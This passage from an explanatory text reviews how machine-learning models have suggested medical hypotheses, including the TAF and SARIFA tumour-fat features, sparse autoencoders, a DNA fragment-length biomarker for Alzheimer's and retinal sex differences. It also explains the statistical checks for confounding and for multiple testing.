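Pathologists then described the ten selected clusters. For each, they looked at 15 patches near the cluster's centre, all from different patients, without knowing the risk scores or the patients' outcomes. In the top cluster they found small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their normal appearance) next to a substantial amount of fat. The team named this the tumour adipose feature, or TAF.

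Another of the ten clusters consisted of out-of-focus areas, mostly with low-grade tumour, and its patches had low risk scores. The model may have responded to the low-grade tumour or to the blur. Grouping the patches cannot show which, but it does alert researchers to a possible artefact. Grouping also cannot show why TAF patches score high. Since the model gave them high scores on their own, something in them must raise the score, but it could be the fat, the look of the tumour cells or the lack of other tissue between the two.

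### How good a sign is TAF?

The percentage of TAF patches alone predicted death from colorectal cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.66 in the first validation set and 0.68 in the second, nearly as well as the full model (0.70 and 0.69). But the team did this analysis as an exploration after applying the model to the validation sets, so the result is not a clean test of a hypothesis fixed in advance.

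Doctors already record how deep a bowel cancer has grown as its T category. Among patients in category T3, whose tumours had all reached a similar depth, the amount of TAF was still associated with survival. The team checked this because a tumour usually reaches fat after growing through the muscle of the bowel wall, so TAF might only reflect depth.

To find out whether people could learn to see TAF, two pathologists and three other researchers studied 50 example patches and practised on 50 more, with feedback. They then labelled 200 new patches, half of them from the TAF cluster. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

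"Right" here means that the person's answer matched the clustering software's label. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either matched the software. They had probably formed a shared idea of TAF that differed slightly from the cluster. This is not a serious problem, because the cluster included some patches without the feature they had described. All five participants co-authored the study, and recognising a pattern in a preselected patch is easier than finding it on a whole slide.

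### Two pathologists and 258 new patients

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) described a harder test, which tested whether pathologists could score TAF with an ordinary microscope and predict survival at another hospital. The study included 258 consecutive eligible patients with cases from 2013 to 2015 at a hospital in Monza, Italy; 119 had stage II colon cancer and 139 had stage III.

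Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, learned to recognise TAF from the published patches and used some of their hospital's archived cases to agree on how to apply it. Each then reviewed all the tumour slides independently, without knowing how long the patients had lived. They scored TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several places) or widespread, and settled disagreements together afterwards.

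They initially gave the same score in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers also report kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for widespread TAF was 0.69, a good result for a new feature. Earlier studies of vessel invasion, which pathologists report routinely, found values of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary stained slides. However, two colleagues who trained together may agree more than pathologists from different hospitals would.

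The team compared survival using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, patients in one group die at twice the rate of those in the other. The ratios below are adjusted for stage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Amount of TAF | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
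| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The main analysis, specified in advance, counted multifocal and widespread cases together as "TAF present". The hazard ratio was 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) for death from any cause and 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) for death from colorectal cancer, though the second interval is consistent with no effect. The table shows that the extra risk came entirely from the widespread group. By eight years, 40 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died, compared with 81 of the other 195, although follow-up had ended earlier for many of the survivors. So the test links widespread TAF to shorter survival, which is a narrower claim than the original one. There is no sign that a small amount of TAF is linked to shorter survival.

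The team then adjusted for age, sex, stage, grade, tumour type, vessel invasion and location in the bowel. Widespread TAF still had a hazard ratio of 1.79 for death from any cause (1.14 to 2.81), and age and stage were the only other factors that remained significant. For death from colorectal cancer, the ratio was 2.19 (1.01 to 4.75). This second estimate is fragile because only 36 patients had died of the cancer and the analysis estimated at least eight effects from those deaths. The team also lacked results for 173 of the 258 patients on mismatch repair, a DNA repair system whose failure is relevant to prognosis.

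The study used new patients and two new scoring pathologists, but it was not fully independent of TAF's discoverers. Several of them were co-authors, and Google helped design the study, though Google's staff did not have access to the complete data. The team describes the study as the first validation of human experts learning from machine learning in pathology. That seems fair, though it covers only one hospital and two pathologists.

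### Pathologists had noticed something similar

In September 2021, five months after the Google study appeared in a journal, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar feature in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (Martin, Grosser and colleagues, 2021). During routine diagnosis, they had noticed that the cells of aggressive tumours often lie directly in fat at the tumour's edge. Scar-like tissue or inflammation usually separates the two, but in these places the surrounding tissue shows no reaction.

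They call a tumour SARIFA-positive if, in even one spot, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells without such a reaction. This definition is more precise than "close to a substantial amount of fat", and the assessment took 21 seconds on average. A quarter of 449 colon cancers were positive. Agreement between two pathologists had a kappa of 0.87 in an earlier group of patients and 0.77 in a later one.

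After adjustment for other risk factors, SARIFA predicted death from colon cancer in the older group, with a hazard ratio of 3.5 (1.3 to 9.1). But in the newer group, which had shorter follow-up, it did not independently predict overall survival or the spread of the cancer.

Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), who included members of both original teams, compared the two features patch by patch in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Of 175 published TAF patches, 66.9% met the definition of SARIFA, including all 25 patches closest to the centre of the cluster. None of the 125 patches without TAF met it. SARIFA therefore looks like a stricter version of TAF. The TAF patches that did not meet the SARIFA definition often had some connective tissue or inflammation between tumour and fat. Sometimes only mucus touched the fat, and in a few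 patches the supposed tumour cells were actually inflammatory cells or small clusters of nerve cells.

The team also asked whether TAF matters when the tumour does not touch the fat. Among 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, 45 had TAF. Patients with these tumours did not have significantly shorter survival than the other 93. The team takes this as a sign that direct contact may be what matters. That may be right, but a comparison of groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and overall survival tended to be shorter with TAF (p = 0.22).

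### What the agreement adds, and whether TAF was new

The agreement is most useful for ruling out technical flukes. TAF could have been an accident of the Graz slides, the scanner or the clustering software, but none of these could have misled pathologists using microscopes in Augsburg. The agreement does much less to rule out confounding, because both teams used past patients' records and SARIFA-positive tumours also tend to have grown deeper and spread to more lymph nodes.

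The two discoveries may not have been fully independent. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2020) posted a preprint in November 2020 with the same title and description of TAF as their published study, which Martin and colleagues discuss in their paper. But the Augsburg ethics approval includes a date in May 2020, which fits Martin and colleagues' account that the idea came from routine work. The date does not prove that account, since the approval may have covered a broader project.

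TAF was new as a named feature that pathologists could score to predict survival. Experts could see it, unlike sex in a retinal photograph, and the Augsburg pathologists found nearly the same feature by eye. Wulczyn and colleagues note that it also resembles a distinction pathologists already made between tumours with a smooth, "pushing" border and those with an irregular, "infiltrating" one. In 49 patients, Martin and colleagues found no correlation between SARIFA and border type and only a weak one with tumour budding. Contact with fat is therefore probably more than a new name for an older sign, though 49 patients is a small sample. The model picked out this pattern from many others that pathologists could see but had no particular reason to count.

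Later evidence is stronger for SARIFA than for TAF. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled adjusted results from earlier studies. SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from their cancer (1.55 to 2.01, in 5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39 to 1.68, in 4,545 patients). The data include a 2025 study of 1,876 patients at two Finnish centres and another of 1,298 patients at three German centres. Every study was retrospective, and two of the analysis's authors work at Augsburg, where SARIFA originated.

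These results are in some tension with those from Monza. One spot of contact is enough for a positive SARIFA result, yet unifocal and multifocal TAF carried no visible extra risk. Direct contact may matter more than the amount of nearby fat. The Monza study may also have been too small to show the extra risk, since its confidence intervals for unifocal and multifocal TAF both include the pooled SARIFA estimates. Scoring both features on the same slides in a large new group of patients would help decide between these explanations.

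The biological work so far has found only associations. Reitsam and colleagues' 2024 study found that two genes involved in handling fatty acids, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in tumours with TAF. But the tissue samples contained many kinds of cell. *ADIPOQ*, which fat cells use to make a hormone, was among the genes more active in SARIFA-positive tumours, so those samples may just have contained more fat. The Finnish study found fewer T cells, which can attack tumours, and more macrophages of a type associated with suppressing immune attack. A 2026 study of 96 patients linked SARIFA to enzymes that break down the material between cells. These results fit the idea that fat feeds the tumour or weakens the body's defence, but they fit equally well with the idea that aggressive tumours are better at invading fat.

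### Splitting a model's activity into features

K-means puts each patch into exactly one cluster, even if the patch shows fat, badly formed glands and immune cells at once. This is partly why researchers cannot tell from the TAF result which of its components matters. A sparse autoencoder instead describes a patch as a sum of several features that researchers can examine separately.

It works on the internal activity of another network, often a foundation model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled data. The foundation model turns a patch into a vector x of perhaps one or two thousand numbers. A single number in x rarely has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each visual concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

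*SCALE* (2026) describes a typical sparse autoencoder for tumour slides. An encoder converts the 1,536 numbers in x into 12,288 features z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average over many patches of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which are never negative. This makes the autoencoder sparse, meaning that most features are at or near zero for any one patch. If the weight λ is too low, many features are active at once and the description is as hard to read as x itself, but raising it too far makes the copy lose information.

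Each feature j has its own direction dⱼ, a column of W_dec, which it adds to the copy in proportion to its activity zⱼ. This makes it easy to trace a prediction. If a classifier computes its score as w · x plus a constant, feature j contributes

zⱼ × (w · dⱼ)

and any difference between x and its copy x̂ contributes the error. Researchers can also set a feature to zero and see how the prediction changes, which tests the model claim directly. For more complicated classifiers they use gradients to estimate each contribution.

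A few features can preserve much of the information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) kept up to 87.8% of a medical imaging model's performance on later tasks with only ten features. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. With 30 features active at a time, it explained over 80% of the variance in the foundation model's vectors, more than k-means did with 30 clusters. To see what a feature represents, the team increases it step by step and uses a diffusion model to generate images of the corresponding tissue. They report that one pattern found this way, cells that bulge outwards like hobnails, marks lung cancers with an *EGFR* mutation. Other laboratories could check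 this with ordinary slides and a gene test.

### Names for features

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features, and someone has to find out what each one means. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) describes 2,048 features learned from prostate cancer slides. The researchers matched 69 of them to growth patterns that pathologists had outlined and left the other 1,979 unnamed. A sign that pathologists don't already know would most likely be among the unnamed features.

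Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, start from words instead. They collected 989 pathology terms from the captions of teaching videos and expressed each slide's vector as a sparse sum, which uses only a few of these terms. A language model then turned the terms that mattered most to the classifier into a short description. As a positive control, they applied the method to seven classification tasks for which pathologists already know the visible differences. They scored each description from 0 to 1 on how much of it was correct and how much of the known answer it included. The method scored 0.50, compared with 0.11 for descriptions based on similarity to every term at once and 0.09 for random terms. Sparsity clearly helps, but with a score of 0.50 on known differences, the method could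 easily describe an unknown one wrongly. The list also contains only terms pathologists already use, so a new sign can appear only as an unusual combination of them.

Even a feature with a convincing name may not behave as expected on new data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, linked one of its sparse autoencoder features to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA* (2026) tested the feature on its own set of genomes and found that it marked the prophages cleanly in some but was noisy or responded to the wrong regions in others.

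### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

One of the clearest examples of a sparse autoencoder leading to a tested medical hypothesis comes from blood samples. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined a foundation model called Pleiades. Its developer, Prima Mente, trained Pleiades on human DNA, including the short fragments that circulate in the blood. The data also recorded methylation, a chemical mark that helps control genes. Prima Mente then used the model's output to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on data from 81 people, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis.

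Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the team expected the classifier to rely on it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and used gradients to find the features that contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments.

This suggested a hypothesis that researchers could test without Pleiades, namely that fragment lengths alone help to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people without it. The team calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From the resulting 2,478 measurements they kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently when they resampled the 81 people, and combined them in a simple regression. They then tested it on 25 people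 from a separate study:

| Measurements used | AUC in 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types that released the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This was a real test, because the measurements follow a fixed rule, the people were new and the regression could have failed. But with only 25 people, the true AUC for fragment length could be close to chance or close to perfect. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap widely, so the study does not show that length predicts better. The hypothesis was also imprecise, because the team used the data to choose measures and regions instead of predicting, for example, that people with Alzheimer's have more short fragments.

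The same regression scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which counts against the signal being a general sign of brain degeneration. This result does not rule out that the Alzheimer's samples were collected differently. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect such artefacts or other confounders instead of the disease, and says that tests in larger groups are under way.

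## Putting the feature into words and ruling out other causes

Fragment length, the DNA property in the Alzheimer's study, already had a name and a unit, but a visual change in a generated image usually has neither. Someone has to look at the altered images, describe what differs, and turn that description into a rule for measuring real images.

The description of a feature depends on who looks, what they know about the model's task, and whether they write down what they see before hearing from anyone else. A specialist who knows that a model predicts diabetes tends to notice signs of diabetes. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, compare this danger to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an ink blot. If researchers interpret their own generated images, it is hard to know whether an idea came from the model or from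 them.

### A panel of specialists

Lang and colleagues gave the changes StylEx found in eye images to a panel of two ophthalmologists, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, an expert in human-computer interaction and a scientist with experience across medical specialties. For chest X-rays, a radiologist replaced the ophthalmologists. Most panellists had also co-written the study.

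The panellists practised on a model that tells cats from dogs. They then saw five animated images for each medical attribute, with the label and the change in the prediction. The clinicians described the change first, and the social scientists worked from the clinicians' notes. Everyone then read all the notes alone and searched the literature before the group met. The social scientists could therefore challenge the explanation, but they did not name the feature independently. When a model that predicts race responded to more visible bones in X-rays, the radiologist suggested bone density. The social scientists pointed out that nutrition and environment can also affect bone density, so a difference would not have to be inborn.

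The medical experts first saw the corneal arcus, the pale ring around the iris, without knowing whether it raised or lowered the prediction, so they noticed that the direction was unexpected. Withholding the direction at first takes almost no effort, and if they had known it from the start, they might have found a reason for it without noticing anything odd.

The panel ran short of time and discussed 15 of the 42 attributes that passed the automatic filter. It described them and suggested possible explanations, but left measuring the features in real images to later studies.

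### Strangers looking at police photographs

Ludwig and Mullainathan used people with no stake in the result. They trained a network on police photographs of defendants in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail each person before trial. Because the network learned from judges' decisions, it is a model of human judgement, not an outcome-trained model. They do not claim that faces predict crime.

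The photograph alone gave an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.780 when the team added the charge, criminal record, age and sex. Age, sex, race, skin tone, four facial impressions from earlier psychology research and people's guesses about the judge's decision together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. The team then generated pairs of faces that differed in predicted risk, from 13% to 41% in one pair.

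The procedure was first tested on a known feature, age. Participants knew only that the faces in each pair differed in some hidden way. They picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. This is an easy positive control, because people already know what ageing looks like.

For jailing, 54 paid online workers each saw 50 pairs and guessed which defendant the judge would detain, with feedback after each guess. Unlike the participants in the age test, they knew what the model predicted. Their accuracy began near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs, whereas people who looked at real photographs were right 51.4% of the time. When asked what differed, nearly 40% of the workers described how well-groomed the person looked. Three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the answers into categories, and a description counted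 only if at least two of them agreed on its category.

Agreement among strangers is better evidence than one researcher's impression, but strangers can share a stereotype. For example, people who know that the task is about jail may look for scruffiness. To check for this, the team had a separate group of 343 people rate 32,881 real photographs for grooming on a nine-point scale, then compared the ratings with the network's predictions. If the first group had only imagined the difference, the ratings should not have tracked the predictions. The ratings did track the predictions, but weakly, with grooming explaining 2.5% of the variation.

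Part of the weakness comes from the measurement. Two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for ratings of age. Averaging helps. If single ratings correlate at r, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The photographs used for the main results had 10.8 ratings each on average, which gives a reliability of about 0.64. Correcting for the remaining noise in the ratings would raise the 2.5% only to about 4%. Many people can therefore agree on a name for a feature and still disagree about how much of it a given picture shows.

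To find a second feature, the team trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and generated new pairs. About 22% of the comments from 52 new participants described a heavier or fuller face. Ratings of real photographs again correlated with the predictions and explained 3.8% of the variation.

Judges were also more likely to release well-groomed defendants and heavy-faced defendants. Together, the two features predicted judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.553, a gain over chance that was 42% of the network's. Measured by R², their coverage was only 18% (0.0061 against the network's 0.0331), so coverage also depends on the choice of score.

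The team also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what drives these decisions. None mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at real photographs, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. This is a useful check of novelty, though the sample is small. The researchers also did not analyze 19,009 of the cases until the journal had accepted the article, and the main findings held in those cases too.

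### Which parts carry over to medicine

The police study went much further than StylEx's panel in turning words into measurements, and a medical team could copy that part directly. One group would describe the altered images, and another would rate real ones without knowing the patients' outcomes. Choosing people to describe the images is harder than it was for faces. Nearly everyone can describe a face, but a layperson looking at a retina may only be able to say that some lines got thinner. That description might still be useful, because it isn't influenced by a theory about blood pressure.

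Neither procedure can easily produce a concept that people lack. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge this limitation, which arises because human participants have to name whatever the network has found.

They also suggest that language models might name the feature, but there is reason for caution. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) erased visible findings from medical images and asked nine leading models about them. The models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased findings. A model that describes what it expects to find is unreliable for identifying what changed between two images.

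Automatic descriptions can also be too broad to test. Lazard and colleagues generated 34 descriptions for 26 tumour classification tasks and labelled them all unvalidated. The one for breast cancers with oestrogen receptors lists glandular structures, several growth patterns, scar-like tissue and two unusual cell types. It doesn't specify how much of any of them a pathologist should expect, so many tumours would match some part of it.

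### Attributes with more than one explanation

Naming a feature makes it much easier to think of confounders. Few rival explanations come to mind for "something in the outer eye predicts low haemoglobin", but once the feature is named as thicker eyeliner, sex is an obvious possible confounder.

Lang and colleagues also built a check for confounding into most of their classifiers by training them to predict the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60, as well as the main label. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance that the patient was female, and a thicker corneal arcus raised the predicted chance of being over 60. The check needs no new patients, but it covers only the factors researchers choose to include. It also can't show whether sex accounts for all of the link with haemoglobin or just some of it.

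The table below gives the panel's leading explanation for each of five attributes, a rival explanation, and an observation that would help to tell the two apart. The panel itself raised some of these comparisons as questions for later work.

| Change and the prediction it raised | Panel's explanation | Rival explanation | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thicker eyeliner: low haemoglobin | Women wear more eyeliner and have lower haemoglobin | Wearers differ in some other way, such as diet | Haemoglobin in wearers and non-wearers of the same sex and age |
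| Thinner corneal arcus: poor blood sugar control | The sickest older patients had left the screening programme | A thick arcus goes with better control at any age | The same comparison within age groups, including patients who left |
| Darker X-ray: abnormal | Sicker patients have X-rays taken in bed, where exposure varies more | Equipment or hospital routines differ | Brightness and disease among bedside X-rays only, then among standing ones, at one hospital |
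| Lower collarbones: Black patient | Black patients in this dataset had fewer bedside X-rays | Posture or the shape of the spine differs | Collarbone height by recorded race in standing X-rays only |
| Paler eyelid margin: poor blood sugar control | Diabetes damages the oil glands in the eyelid | Make-up, medicines or irritants | Gland examinations in people without make-up, matched for age and sex |

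For the corneal arcus, the team plotted blood sugar and diabetic eye disease against age and found a pattern that fits the panel's explanation. This gives the explanation some support, but confirming or ruling it out would require data from patients who are missing from the dataset.

The X-ray exposure result shows why a description needs a measurement. The abstract of Lang and colleagues' article refers to underexposed X-rays, while the results describe overexposed, darker ones. Comparing the average brightness of normal and abnormal X-rays would show which description is correct.

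The panel was also surprised that the model associated higher collarbones with White patients. Collarbones tend to appear higher in bedside X-rays, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these because they have higher hospitalisation rates in the United States. But in this dataset, bedside views made up 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients, which fits the association the model had learned.

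The same counts limit how much this explanation can do. Among all patients not recorded as Black, the bedside share was 75.1%. A classifier that knew only the type of view would have an AUC of

0.5 + (0.751 − 0.689) / 2 = 0.53

whereas the model scored 0.96. The panel may well be right about the collarbones, but the type of view can account for very little of the model's ability to predict race.

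The eyelid result is the most interesting candidate for a new sign. Because everyone in the dataset had diabetes, gland disease could explain the result only if it were worse in people whose blood sugar is poorly controlled. Studies showing that gland disease is more common in people with diabetes don't establish this.

### Eyeliner and haemoglobin in invented numbers

Stratification means comparing people within groups that share a suspected confounder. The table below uses invented numbers for 4,000 patients.

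| Group | Eyeliner: low haemoglobin / all | No eyeliner: low haemoglobin / all |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 120 / 600 (20%) | 80 / 400 (20%) |
| Women 50 and over | 30 / 300 (10%) | 70 / 700 (10%) |
| Men under 50 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 1,000 (2%) |
| Men 50 and over | 0 / 0 | 60 / 1,000 (6%) |
| Everyone | 150 / 900 (16.7%) | 230 / 3,100 (7.4%) |

Across all the patients, low haemoglobin is more than twice as common in people who wear eyeliner. Eyeliner alone would predict it with an AUC of 0.59. Among women of the same age group it predicts nothing, because the rates are identical. If F is eyeliner, Y is low haemoglobin and Z is the combination of age and sex, then

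I(F; Y) > 0 but I(F; Y | Z) = 0

so eyeliner carries information about haemoglobin only until someone knows the patient's age and sex.

Stratifying by sex alone would have left a difference that a researcher could have mistaken for a real sign. Among all the women in the table, 16.7% of those with eyeliner have low haemoglobin, compared with 13.6% of those without. The gap arises because younger women wear eyeliner more often and also have low haemoglobin more often.

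The table provides no evidence about eyeliner in men, because none of them wear it. Equal rates in a sample also don't prove equal rates in the population. With 600 and 400 women in the youngest group, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points.

### What the checks can and cannot rule out

Stratification can rule out a confounder that researchers have measured accurately and divided finely enough, but not one that nobody recorded. For example, if women with heavy periods wore more eyeliner, a table split by age and sex would still show a link.

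Comparing people within age groups also can't correct for missing patients. If the sickest older people have left a screening programme, the data include only those who stayed, and the comparison may still give the wrong answer about people with diabetes in general.

Adjusting for the wrong factor can hide a real effect. In the police study, each extra point for grooming was associated with a detention rate that was 2.0 percentage points lower. This difference fell to 1.2 points after the team adjusted for demographics, facial impressions and people's guesses. When they also adjusted for how heavy the face looked, it fell to 1.0 point and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Perhaps grooming was partly a stand-in for those other features. But one of the facial impressions was competence, and people may look more competent because they are well-groomed. In that case, the adjustment removed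 part of the effect the team wanted to measure. The link between heavy faces and detention barely changed. Both features still predicted decisions after separate adjustments for apparent mental health and social class.

**A new dataset** helps when the suspected confounder works differently in it. Photographs taken after everyone has removed their make-up would test whether the haemoglobin model relies on eyeliner. Data from a second clinic where women wear make-up and men do not would have the same confounding, however many patients it added. If a feature stops predicting the outcome in new data, the original link may have been false, or the camera or mix of patients may be different.

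**A negative-control outcome** is something the feature should not predict unless a confounder remains uncontrolled. Suppose a researcher has stratified the invented data by sex but forgotten age. Among women, wearing eyeliner would then predict less need for reading glasses. Haemoglobin has no obvious connection with reading glasses, but age does, so the researcher would be able to spot the mistake. Research on sudden cardiac death uses a placebo outcome for a similar purpose.

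The suspected confounder must also affect the control outcome. Using reading glasses as the control would reveal leftover confounding by age but might miss confounding by diet, so finding no association is reassuring only about causes that affect both outcomes. An association is also ambiguous if the feature itself could affect the control outcome.

Ludwig and Mullainathan could test the features by altering faces, because people see a defendant's face before deciding whether to detain them. Medical researchers lack this option because altering a photograph does not change the patient's blood sugar. Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly changed the grooming or heaviness of generated faces, attached random criminal records, and asked online workers whom they would detain. The workers were more likely to choose defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. The effect was about as large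 as moving a defendant 4 percentile points in predicted risk of rearrest for grooming, and 6 points for heaviness. Because the workers were not judges, the results are only suggestive evidence about courts.

### From "paler eyelids" to a full hypothesis

"Paler eyelids are a sign of poor blood sugar control" is a reasonable description of what StylEx found. It doesn't say which patients, how pale, compared with whom, or what would count against it. HbA1c, the blood test behind the label, reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months, and the model's cut-off was 9%. A full version could read as follows, with design numbers chosen for illustration:

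The hypothesis is that, among adults aged 40 to 69 with diabetes, those with an HbA1c of 9% or more have paler lower eyelid margins than those below 9%. The groups are matched for sex, skin tone and age (to within five years), and everyone is photographed without eye make-up. Two people who do not know the blood results outline the margin in each photograph. Software corrects the colours using a colour card in the picture, then calculates redness as R / (R + G + B) from the average red, green and blue values. A lower number means a paler margin. Redness should be at least 0.2 standard deviations lower in the group with the higher HbA1c. The hypothesis fails if the 95% confidence interval excludes a reduction that large.

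If there is no true difference, about 800 people in each group would almost always be enough to reject the hypothesis. The hypothesis leaves out the oil glands because they belong to a separate claim about the process. If eyelid paleness also appears in patients whose glands are healthy, it could still be a useful sign, but the panel's explanation for it would be wrong or incomplete.

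## Testing the hypothesis on new patients and teaching it to experts

Researchers still have to test a written hypothesis, like the one about eyelid paleness, on new patients. Delavari and colleagues did this with their hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ, then tried to teach ophthalmologists the differences they had confirmed. Their procedure is worth copying, although some of their results are weaker than they look.

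### From a classifier to 14 hypotheses

The team trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. About two-thirds came from a public collection and the rest from Vancouver General Hospital. An ophthalmologist excluded photographs of diseased eyes, because some eye diseases are more common in one sex and the network might have learned to detect those instead. On held-out photographs, its AUC was 0.658 for the public collection and 0.728 for Vancouver. Poplin and colleagues' network reached 0.97, but it was trained on about 540 times as many images.

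As a negative control, the team trained a network on shuffled sex labels, and it scored 0.480 and 0.422. The second score is a little odd, since its 95% confidence interval (0.351 to 0.495) excludes chance. The Vancouver test set held 240 photographs of 120 people, and the team calculated the interval as if all 240 were independent, which makes it too narrow. A network trained on random labels also responds to some feature of the images, which may happen to be more common in one sex. Training on twenty different shuffles would show how far such coincidences can move the score from chance.

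The team combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation to see what the real network had learned. The resulting maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. They also used activation maximisation, which starts from a photograph and changes its pixels step by step to raise the network's "male" or "female" output. In the "male" versions, thick tubes that looked like vessels appeared and the disc became sharper, while in the "female" versions the disc faded. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), also describes a dark ring around the disc in the "male" images.

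These are impressions, and the team had picked the settings that gave the most interpretable pictures. They then turned the impressions into 14 hypotheses, each with a predicted direction and a formula that anyone can compute without the sex classifier. One hypothesis is that the area around the disc is darker in men. To measure this, software converts the photograph to grey, shifts its average brightness to 0.5, and averages the grey values in a ring from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times the disc's radius. For measurements of the vessels, other software traces them and turns them into a graph of branches that meet at nodes.

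### Exploration and verification

If all 14 hypotheses were false, testing each at the usual 0.05 level would still produce 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

The team therefore split its new photographs into an exploration set of 100 images and a verification set of 400. It screened all 14 hypotheses on the exploration set without correcting for multiple comparisons, then retested the ones that passed on the verification set. A false hypothesis would have to pass both tests by chance, so the expected number of false positives falls to 14 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.035.

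Nine hypotheses reached the second stage, and five passed. The effect size here is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Predicted difference | Effect size, 100 images | Effect size, 400 images | Adjusted P, 400 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel nodes in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
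| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| More vessel coverage in men, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| More vessel coverage in men, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 (reversed) | 0.40 |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 (reversed) | 0.42 |
| More vessel coverage in men, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

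The confirmed differences are small. Men averaged 351 branches and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group. The article reports that nine measures passed in the exploration set, but its results include ten P values below 0.05. The team did not retest the tenth measure, vessel coverage in the macula.

Every effect was smaller in the second, larger set of photographs. Some shrinkage is normal after this kind of screening. With 50 men and 50 women, a difference had to reach about 0.33 standard deviations to pass, which is more than any of the nine showed in the larger set. A true difference of 0.25 could pass only if chance exaggerated it. The drop in the branch count difference from 1.07 to 0.27 is harder to explain this way, because it is more than three times its standard error. The two sets of photographs may have differed in some other way, such as sharpness.

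Splitting the data also reduces sensitivity. A true difference of 0.25 had at best about a 27% chance of passing both stages. Testing all 14 hypotheses once on all 500 photographs, with the strictest common correction, would have raised that chance to about 54%. A split is worth the lost sensitivity when researchers use the first set to choose or refine their measurements. Here the team had already fixed all 14, so a single corrected test would probably have been better.

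### The Benjamini-Hochberg correction

The second stage still involved nine tests, so the team corrected for that with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings among those that researchers accept. They sort the P values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank i with a limit:

limit = 0.05 × i / 9

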